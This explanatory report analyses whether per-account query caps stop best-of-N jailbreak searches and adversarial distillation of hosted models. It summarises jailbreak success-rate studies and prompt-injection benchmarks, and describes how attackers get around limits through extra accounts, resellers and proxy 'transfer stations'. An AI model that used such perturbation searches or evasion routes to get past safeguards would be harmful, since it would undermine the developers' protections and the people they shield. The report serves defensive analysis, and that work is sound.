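# Query budgets as a defense against search-based jailbreaks and model distillation

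## Query budgets and the two attacks they are meant to stop

A query budget is the total number of queries an attacker can make to an AI model that someone else runs. A query is one request and the model's answer to it, which company reports often call an exchange. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Every outside request therefore goes through the company's servers, and the company can count it, charge for it, delay it or refuse it.

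A query budget caps the number of queries to hinder two kinds of attack that rely on making many of them. In a search-based jailbreak, a program tries one input after another until the model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Attackers can get around a cap by opening more accounts, waiting for limits to reset, or finding methods that need fewer queries. Whether the cap is useful therefore depends on how much time, money or effort it adds to an attack.

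### How outsiders reach a hosted model

Most people use these models through a subscription to a chat application or coding tool. Software developers open an account and receive an API key, a secret string that identifies them when their programs send requests through the application programming interface (API). They usually pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Large companies often buy the same models through a cloud provider they already use. Anthropic's *Feature availability* lists subscription plans, the company's own developer console and cloud services run with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI also sells its models through Amazon's cloud, under the customer's existing billing arrangements.

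Customers can also reach models through resellers. Some are legitimate aggregators that put several companies' models behind one interface, and some exist to serve customers the developer has excluded. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) warned of distillation by China-based companies. According to their announcement, carried in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, these companies were gaining access through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators, shared premium subscriptions and proxy networks.

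The route by which customers reach a model affects who can count their queries. Amazon's cloud offers Anthropic's Claude models through two services. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates one, while Amazon processes the data on the other, Bedrock. Anthropic also sets the limits on the service it operates, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

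### Where a provider can set a limit

A rate limit caps the queries or tokens one account may use in a given time, such as a minute or a day. Providers also cap spending, and they raise both limits as a customer builds up a record. The three companies' published rules differ mostly in what a customer has to do to get higher limits.

| Provider | Who shares one limit | Spending ceiling, lowest to highest standard paid tier | What moves a customer up |
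|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or project | $500 to $200,000 a month | $100, then $500, in total purchases |
| Anthropic | An organisation | $500 to $200,000 a month | Usage history and account standing |
| Google | A project | $250 to $100,000 or more | $100 paid and 3 days' wait, then $1,000 paid and 30 days' wait |

The per-minute limits are generous. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer who has bought $5 of credit may send 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute to the company's larger models. A program sending 10,000 queries of 500 tokens each would reach the token limit first but still finish in five minutes. The $500 monthly spending limit restricts sustained use much more. An account that used a million tokens every minute for a month would use about 43 billion tokens, which would stay under $500 only if they cost around a cent per million.

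Some rules restrict new customers more than established ones. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a starting tier with lower limits for new organisations, which the company presents as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. It also describes a separate limit on how fast an organisation's token use may grow. Customers can't move up Anthropic's tiers by depositing money or making purchases. Google requires customers to wait as well as pay before they move up, and limits those in its lowest paid tier to $10 of spending in any ten minutes. Providers can also raise their prices or ban accounts.

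OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: preventing abuse, sharing access fairly and managing the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is somebody flooding the service with requests. The limits are not estimates of what an attacker needs, and a limit that keeps the servers running for everyone else can easily be far too high to interrupt a jailbreak search.

### One success or a large collection

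*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the simplest search-based jailbreaks. A program takes a harmful request, makes small random changes to how the text is written, and sends it to the target model. A second model grades the answer. The program repeats this with new random changes until it gets a harmful answer or reaches N attempts, a limit set in advance that went up to 10,000 in the text experiments. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

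An attacker who wants forbidden instructions needs to get them only once. Earlier refusals use up time and money, but they don't make the final answer less useful. The attacker also doesn't need a prompt that works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time.

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to produce answers similar to those of a stronger one, the teacher. The person doing it sends prompts to the teacher, stores each prompt with its answer, and trains the student on these pairs. If the teacher shows its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it writes before a final answer, the student can learn from that too. The technique is mostly legitimate, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum,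 an industry body for the leading AI developers, uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for copying that often goes through covert access and breaks the developer's terms. The Forum's safety concern is that a copy may pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

Security researchers often use a broader term, model extraction, for recovering a model's behaviour or its parameters (the numbers fixed in training) through its query interface. Distillation is one way to extract behaviour. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model that has billions of them, although an attacker may recover some components. Providers' public complaints are about the copying of behaviour.

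Distillation requires many answers from the target model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the attacker can collect and how much computing power is available for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories.

The same cap affects the two attackers differently. A jailbreak search stopped before its first success has produced nothing, but one that succeeds on the third try, before reaching the cap, is unaffected. A distiller stopped halfway can still train on the half of the data set it has collected. A simple jailbreak search also repeats a request that the provider wants the model to refuse, whereas a distiller can ask ordinary questions. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt requesting careful data analysis,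 which is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at one particular request has the same chance p of success, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

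1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a p = 0.1 chance of success, a cap of 50 attempts is almost useless, because the attacker succeeds within the cap more than 99% of the time. With p = 0.001, the same cap limits the attacker's chance of success to about 5%, but 1,000 attempts would raise it to 63%.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
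|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 99.5% | nearly 100% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 39% | nearly 100% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 63% | 693 |

While p × N is well below 1, the chance of success is roughly p × N, so halving the cap roughly halves the risk. At p = 0.001, going from 50 attempts to 25 cuts the attacker's chance from 4.9% to 2.5%. At p = 0.1, the same change only lowers it from 99.5% to 93%. Query caps and refusal training therefore depend on each other. A cap helps when the model already refuses nearly every attempt, but does very little when one attempt in ten gets through.

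Researchers usually test many requests and report an attack success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, as the expected share of test requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If 40 of 100 requests each yield at least one harmful answer within 50 attempts, the measured ASR@50 is 40%.

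This is a share of requests, so it can be high even when almost every individual answer is a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with p = 0.01. A single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, although the model's behaviour is the same on every attempt.

The measured success rate also depends on who judges the answers. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2, 100 times with the same wording. The success rate was 100% when measured by a check for stock refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing. Some of the outputs were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Repeating a request gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as it gives the attacker more chances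 to succeed. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of useless answers and its errors are independent, a run of 100 useless answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

Nguyen and colleagues mention two weak points in the formula. An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to improve the next prompt, so p rises during the search. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half the requests in a test set have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.0001, the average is about 0.05, and the formula uses that average to predict a success rate of 92% after 50 attempts. The real figure is 50%, because the attacker breaks nearly all the easy requests and hardly any of the hard ones. Feng and colleagues therefore give every request its own p, and a spread of this kind can produce the power law that measured success rates tend to follow as N grows.

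### Two budgets for copying a model

Distillation depends on the supply of questions worth asking as well as the number of queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates the attacker's query budget, Q, from a data budget, D, the number of distinct prompts the attacker has available. In the paper's experiments, D was 5,231 school mathematics problems. Asking each problem once takes 5,231 queries, while asking each one four times takes 20,924 queries with the same D and lets the attacker discard wrong answers. When Q is smaller than D, the attacker must choose which prompts to send.

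Money, quotas, rate limits, monitoring and bans all limit Q, as does the attacker's skill at getting around them. D depends on how hard it is to write or find good prompts, which the provider largely can't control. Libon and colleagues treat everything the attacker does on their own machines, such as filtering answers and training the student, as free, since no provider can restrict it. This is a convention for comparing defenses, although training a large model is expensive.

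Earlier work on extraction generally gave the attacker one query budget and assumed one query per prompt. The distinction between total queries (Q) and distinct prompts (D) matters for a provider choosing a limit. An attacker with a few excellent problems may want to ask about each of them many times, and a cap on Q would first reduce the repeats. If the attacker planned to ask each question only once, the same cap would reduce the number of questions they could ask. D hardly matters for a best-of-N jailbreak, because a program can easily generate new variations of a request.

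### Nominal and effective limits

All the limits in the published tables apply to some kind of customer account. The nominal limit is the allowance on one account, and the effective limit is the total an attacker can send through all the accounts they control. The provider counts each account's queries separately, so unless it links the accounts, an attacker with twenty of them has twenty full allowances. If each account is capped at 50 attempts, the attacker gets 1,000. For a request with p = 0.001, the extra accounts raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 5% to 63%.

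An attacker can't get a higher query limit by creating extra API keys, because Google applies one limit to all the keys in a project, and Anthropic and OpenAI set limits for whole organisations. The attacker needs accounts that belong to separate customers, or appear to. Buying through a cloud service or a reseller can help, because the developer may have no easy way to tell that the buyer already has an account elsewhere.

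Attackers can also get more queries by waiting. A single account limited to 50 queries a day can send 1,000 in twenty days, so a rate limit with no cap on the total only delays a patient attacker. Banning an account permanently stops its queries, but Anthropic reports that new accounts replace banned ones, and that one reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

A thousand queries at a fixed price cost the same whether they come from one account or twenty, so an attacker saves nothing by splitting the traffic unless the new accounts come with free credit or flat-rate subscriptions. But a short search is cheap. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of running their attack on GPT-4o with N = 100 at $9, and it reached a success rate of 50%. At ten times the price, it would cost $90, which would deter very few people who seriously wanted the answer. The same increase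 would matter much more to a distiller who needs millions of answers.

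## Three views on whether limiting queries helps

People mostly take one of three positions on query limits. Some think that limits, combined with monitoring, make large attacks expensive enough to matter. Others think limits barely slow attackers, who can open new accounts or switch to another company. A third group would focus less on the number of queries and more on making each answer less useful to an attacker. Nearly all the public argument concerns distillation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complained about it in February 2026. The same reasoning applies to jailbreak searches, but it sometimes leads to a different conclusion.

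### Large campaigns cost money and leave traces

One argument for limits is that a company copying a broad set of skills has to send a great many prompts to its target's servers and pay for the answers. Anthropic reports that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in three Chinese campaigns differed from normal use. It detected one campaign, by MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Monitoring can therefore find a campaign in time to interrupt it. But the campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

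The US government set out its position in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the advisory behind the September announcement. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, and recommends three immediate actions to US AI companies:

1. Detect suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
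2. Subtly change the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that copying pays less.
3. Share intelligence among model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, so that a campaign spread across several of them becomes visible.

For detection, the agencies suggest comparing subscribers' usage with what they pay, and looking for traffic on the scale of a large enterprise and for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. A flat-rate subscription shared by a team of developers would stand out in the first check. Immediate maximum usage is suspicious because an honest new customer usually needs time to build a product before it has a million tokens a minute to send.

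None of these actions lowers the cap for every customer. The cap supports monitoring by forcing a large attacker to spread traffic over many accounts, and monitoring then looks for accounts that behave alike. Suppose a distiller wants a million answers and gets 1,000 from each account before the provider caps or bans it. The number of answers per account is the account yield, m. An attacker who needs Q queries needs Q/m accounts, which is 1,000 here. If better monitoring reduces m to 100, the distiller needs 10,000 accounts. With more accounts, the distiller is also more likely to make a mistake that links them, such as using one payment card twice.

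Distillers do seem to care about price. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, explains that buying answers gives a company more computing power without buying chips, and lets it pay as it goes instead of committing to a large cluster. If answers were expensive and the supply unreliable, they would be a much poorer substitute for chips.

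Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that distillation was ultimately a technical problem. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* describes how OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find users who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data.

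A jailbreak search takes far fewer queries than distillation, but they can be easier to notice. Few honest customers receive hundreds of refusals to variations of one dangerous request. If the model refuses nearly every attempt, a provider that recognised the attempts as variations of one request could suspend the account long before the search was likely to succeed.

### Attackers replace the accounts they lose

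In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) argues that the campaigns are an offshoot of a much larger trade. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a gray market supplies it to students, professors, programmers and hobbyists there. Uren draws on Zilan Qian's profile of this market in the newsletter ChinaTalk to describe separate suppliers for accounts, foreign phone numbers and payment services. Some suppliers forge identity documents. If the forgeries fail, agents recruit people in low-income countries to pass the identity checks in person. Customers then connect through "transfer stations", proxy services that forward their queries to the American provider and conceal their origin.

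A distiller who uses this market shares the cost of replacing banned accounts with many other customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, gives the example of CloseAI, a transfer station that lists a "ban cost" beside its ordinary operating expenses. Even so, according to Uren, Chinese users pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Resellers manage this partly by collecting free sign-up credits and dividing one subscription among several people. Some secretly send customers' requests to a cheaper model.

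Transfer stations also sell logs of their customers' requests and the model's answers, which Chinese developers can use as training data. A developer who buys these logs doesn't have to write or send any queries, but can't choose the questions. The logs come from many people asking about their own work, so there may be no repetitive prompts for a provider to detect. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but purchases of other people's conversations are harder to prevent.

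OpenAI described the same difficulty in a memo to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that the company had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defenses. OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), distillation techniques became more sophisticated in response to safeguards the company added. If attackers adjust every time, a provider can't assume that account yield will stay the same from year to year.

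The argument applies to companies as well as accounts. Several companies sell models strong enough to teach a weaker one, so an attacker blocked by one can turn to whichever rival has the weakest defenses. A careful provider would then lose some revenue and protect only its own model. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies already spread their queries over several providers and have software that automatically switches to another route when one is blocked. CNAS adds that a single model can have several hosts. Amazon promises users of its cloud service that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer, so even a developer with excellent monitoring may not see a campaign there.

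Moving to the least protected provider works best when the models are interchangeable. Lambert thinks good mathematical training data is now available from many sources, but that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than other models at carrying out tasks independently. MiniMax's quick move to the new Claude model also suggests that distillers care which model they copy. A company with a real lead in some skill can therefore make copying that skill more expensive, at least until a rival with weaker defenses catches up. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, other Chinese developers can distill from that developer's model without facing the American company's limits.

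Jailbreak attackers can get around a query limit by using methods that need fewer queries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers should test defenses against attackers who know about them and adapt, not just against a fixed collection of old attacks. Query caps should be tested the same way. Best-of-N doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, so a cap that stops it may still allow more than enough queries for a search that improves after each refusal. Attackers can also share successful prompts. If a shared prompt works 20% of the time, as Hughes and colleagues found when they resubmitted their own successful prompts, another person has a nearly even chance of succeeding within three tries, which no practical cap would prevent.

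People who doubt account limits disagree about what to do instead. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls private defenses triage, because distillers expect large benefits and almost no punishment. It proposes restricting exports to the companies responsible, then sanctioning individuals and proxy services, and finally blocking the companies from the American financial system if they continue. Uren finds action against particular companies more promising than limits, but doubts that the US government will risk its relations with Beijing. In June 2026 the government held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Uren thinks the brief US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models.

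### Make each answer less useful to an attacker

A provider can only partly control how many queries an attacker makes, but it decides what its model returns. Any improvement to those outputs applies to every account, including resellers' accounts and accounts the provider has failed to link.

For jailbreaks, this means lowering p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the earlier case, 1,000 attempts at p = 0.001 gave the attacker a 63% chance of success. A cap of 100 attempts would reduce this to about 10%, as would better refusal training or filtering that lowered p to 0.0001. The attacker could get back to 63% under the cap by using ten accounts, but would need 10,000 attempts to do so at the lower p. It is hard for the provider to lower p this far without also refusing many legitimate requests.

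The simplest measure against distillation is to hide the reasoning trace. Many American developers already do this, according to CNAS. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google quickly stopped showing Gemini's traces to users. Because the trace is hidden from every customer, the provider doesn't need to identify who is distilling the model. But honest customers also lose information they might have used to check an answer.

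The alternative is output perturbation, which means changing the answers to make them worse training data. Anthropic is developing safeguards that it hopes will make Claude's answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend changing answers only for suspected distillers, which spares most customers but requires the provider to identify the suspects. Mistakenly altering a customer's answers could also be worse than mistakenly banning them, because a banned customer knows about the ban and can complain, while one who receives subtly altered answers may unknowingly rely on them.

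Attackers have begun to respond to these measures too. The agencies report that some distillers test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete, which would produce a substitute for the missing trace. Hiding the trace also does little against other uses of a strong model. CNAS lists three: generating new training examples, cleaning existing data, and grading the student's answers while it learns. A grade may be a single number, and it is hard to see how a provider could make that number useless for training but keep it accurate for a customer who wants their own work graded.

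### How much is at stake, and for whom

All of these defenses cost money or inconvenience customers, so their value depends partly on how much distillation helps the companies that do it. The three agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy, and "not merely a supplement". Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, disagrees in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She sees strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but considers it unlikely that distillation is the main reason they keep up. Chinese engineers also make real innovations, and distillation supplies data for only part of the training process. It can't give anyone the model file, and American companies lose other secrets through hacking and departing employees.

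In Anthropic's three cases, Lambert expects the answers DeepSeek collected to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thinks the much larger collections by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve theirs. He also says that answers from another model can help only so much. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts at problems and learn from those that succeed, and generating the attempts takes most of the computing.

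CNAS replies that the companies compete in a harsh market and wouldn't spend so much effort on distillation if it didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth the expense, but it doesn't show that distillation is the main source of their progress. Access sells at a steep discount, so even a modest benefit could justify the expense. CNAS says that measuring the effect directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data. Analysts outside the companies can't do this because they have neither the data nor the baseline model.

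The agencies' list of copied models also has problems. According to the list, DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had come out that January. The agencies also say Moonshot distilled OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where no query limit applies. These entries don't refute the evidence of organised campaigns, but they are a reason for caution about the advisory's more specific claims, such as that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had already reported in July that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claims about that model, and that some of them drew attention to its technical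 innovations instead.

Critics also question the motives behind the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and an attempt to suppress competition. It also accused the US of a double standard, saying that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The ministry has an interest in defending Chinese companies, but some Americans make similar points.

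In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert argues that the phrase "distillation attack" gives a bad name to a standard technique. Large American companies' terms of service generally forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing products, but the companies have rarely enforced this. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly." Lambert does want providers to stop people from faking identities or extracting hidden reasoning, but he would call those acts jailbreaking or abuse. He fears that a campaign against distillation will lead to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the established companies from competition. For instance, rules that made Chinese open models legally risky to use in the US would hurt American academics and small companies that build on them.

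The companies making the accusations have something to gain. Chinese models compete with theirs, often at lower prices. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are. Critics also complain that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without permission, and Musk accused Anthropic of "stealing training data at massive scale". The Just Security article replies that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, whereas the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. It bases its case for sanctions on national security and doesn't claim that the American companies are innocent.

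Calling distillation "theft" is also legally doubtful. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks a trade secret claim over distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to succeed under current law. It also warns that if every breach of a website's terms counted as theft, the concept would have no clear limit. A provider can still set limits or close accounts, because it doesn't have to prove theft to refuse service to a customer who breaks its terms.

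People who agree that Chinese companies depend on distillation can still disagree about whether to stop it. Kratsios thinks the dependence will make those companies vulnerable as detection improves. But Lambert relays a concern from the investor Kevin Xu, who calls distillation a crutch. Xu thinks taking it away would give American companies a short-term lead, but might also force their Chinese rivals to learn how to take the lead themselves.

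### Where the views are compatible

A provider can act on more than one of these views at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend both monitoring and altering answers, and Anthropic is working on both. CNAS thinks bans on individual accounts can't keep up with the resellers, but concludes that companies should monitor more widely. It wants them to exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that they can tell when they face the same campaign without revealing their customers' text. Uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law has slowed this kind of cooperation. Toner wants the government to clarify the antitrust rules, and favours monitoring that also catches scams and cyberattacks. She warns that measures against distillation are likely to flag some legitimate customers.

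Someone could also favour a different defense for each attack. They might use monitoring against distillation, because a long campaign leaves time to detect it, and defend against jailbreaks by making each attempt less likely to succeed.

The remaining disagreement is largely about facts. People who favour limits expect replacement accounts to be expensive and long campaigns to be detectable, while critics expect accounts to be cheap and attacks to need fewer and fewer queries. The case for changing the answers depends on whether providers can do it without making their models worse for everyone else.

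| Question of fact | Answer that favours query limits | Answer that counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| How does jailbreak success grow with attempts? | Most requests take thousands of attempts | A few dozen attempts are enough |
| How much does a search gain by learning from refusals? | It still needs many queries | It succeeds within an ordinary customer's allowance |
| How many answers does a useful copy take? | Millions | A few thousand well-chosen ones |
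| Can providers make answers poor training data but keep them useful? | No, so they must limit volume | Yes, so volume matters less |
| Can providers link an attacker's accounts? | Usually, and early in the campaign | Rarely, or only after the attacker has the data |
| Who bears the cost of tighter limits? | Mostly attackers | Mostly honest customers |

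## How jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts

Whether a cap of 50 or 5,000 attempts would stop a jailbreak search depends on how fast the success rate rises with more attempts. The most detailed public measurements come from the best-of-N study by Hughes and colleagues, released in December 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

### The best-of-N experiments

The researchers used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. They tried each request up to 10,000 times. For each attempt, a program randomly shuffled some characters, altered others and changed capitalization, while keeping the text readable. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged and removed the false alarms. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

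| Model | Success within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests sent once and unaltered, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. Of the jailbreaks that eventually succeeded, 53% to 71% did so within the first 100 attempts on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A cap of 100 attempts would have prevented most of the successes on Gemini, but fewer than half on the other models.

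Over 500 attempts, randomly altered text requests had success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as requests repeated without changes. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, didn't reliably stop the attack, because the changes to the input still produced varied answers. Setting it to zero reduced the success rate by 27.7 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus.

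The method also worked on images and sound. For images, the program drew the request as text in random sizes, colours and positions. For audio, it varied the speed, pitch and background noise of a spoken request. With up to 7,200 attempts, the image attack succeeded on 25% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 88% of those to Claude 3 Opus. The audio attack succeeded on 59% to 87% of requests, depending on the model.

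### Repeated attempts on newer models

All the models in the table date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, resisted jailbreaks somewhat better. In an online discussion of the study, Hughes and colleagues reported a success rate of 69.2% on OpenAI's o1-mini after 3,000 attempts, compared with nearly 90% on GPT-4o mini.

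The closest measurements on models in use in 2026 concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent will read and follow them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each task. Unlike best-of-N, this attack revised its text in response to what the agent did. The results for five of the models were:

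| Model | Success on the first attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% |

The first attempt succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 than against Sonnet 5, but the attacker eventually succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.5. A provider therefore can't choose a query cap from the first-attempt success rate alone. If all 64 attempts on GPT-5.5 had been independent and no better than the first, the success rate could have reached 27% at most, so the successes beyond that must have come from the attacker's revisions.

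More attempts don't help every attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack broke 2 of 80 test scenarios, and changing its turn limit did not improve the result. A program that adapted its attacks broke 6 of the 80 within 25 queries. Neither experiment measures how success grows under blind repetition, so the 2024 data are still the best evidence on that.

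### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that their success rates roughly follow the formula

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b).

The logarithm is the natural one. Its negative is 0 when the success rate is 100% and rises as the success rate falls. A larger a raises the curve, which means less success at the start, and b determines how quickly success grows with more attempts. When both axes are logarithmic, the formula is a straight line with steepness b.

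Fitting −log(ASR@N) = aN^(−b) to the attack success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 attempts gives a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold cut in N therefore multiplies −log(ASR@N) by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. At 10,000 attempts the success rate is 78%, so −log(ASR@N) is about 0.25. At 1,000 attempts it rises to about 0.47, which gives a success rate of 63% and matches the measured rate. The success rate falls to 41% at 100 attempts and would fall to about 19% at 10.

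Lowering a provider's cap from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 would prevent only about a fifth of the successes, while lowering it from 100 to 10 would prevent more than half. Attackers also gain less from each additional attempt. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the cost of the run against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from $14 to $1,352. If success kept growing along the same curve, breaking 90% of the requests would take roughly 200,000 attempts per request.

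The same calculation for the other models in the table gives values of b from 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini, although Hughes and colleagues describe b as similar for many models and a as varying a lot. Cutting the number of attempts tenfold multiplies −log(ASR@N) by 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.9 for GPT-4o mini, a large enough difference to matter when choosing a cap.

The researchers also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points and tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break. One reason was that the procedure assigned zero chance of success to any request that hadn't succeeded during the run, although some would have succeeded with more attempts.

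### Why a power law appears

The power law N^(−b) is surprising here. If each attempt at a single request independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference using the best-of-N data. Each HarmBench request followed the exponential formula, but p varied widely between requests. A few with a tiny p kept the average failure rate up long after the program had broken the others.

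This produces a power law for roughly the following reason. After N attempts at every request, the program has almost certainly broken those with p well above 1/N and has probably failed on those with p well below 1/N, so the average failure rate is close to the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share is proportional to (1/N)^α for some number α, the failure rate falls as N^(−α).

The exact version needs a distribution for p. A common choice is Beta(α, β), a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is

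f(p) = p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. A small α means that many requests have p close to 0, while a large β means that few have p close to 1.

To find the average failure rate, multiply each request's failure rate by the density and integrate:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N × f(p) dp, with p going from 0 to 1.

The factor (1 − p)^N combines with the (1 − p)^(β − 1) already in the density and raises its exponent to β + N − 1. The integral now has the same form as the one that defines B, but with β + N in place of β. The average failure rate is therefore

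1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

The constant B can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole: B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y) / Γ(x + y). Substituting this and cancelling Γ(α) gives

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

The first bracket doesn't depend on N, so call it C. In the second bracket, the argument of the lower gamma function is larger by α. For large N, adding α to the argument multiplies the gamma function by about N^α, so the bracket is close to N^(−α). This leaves

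1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α).

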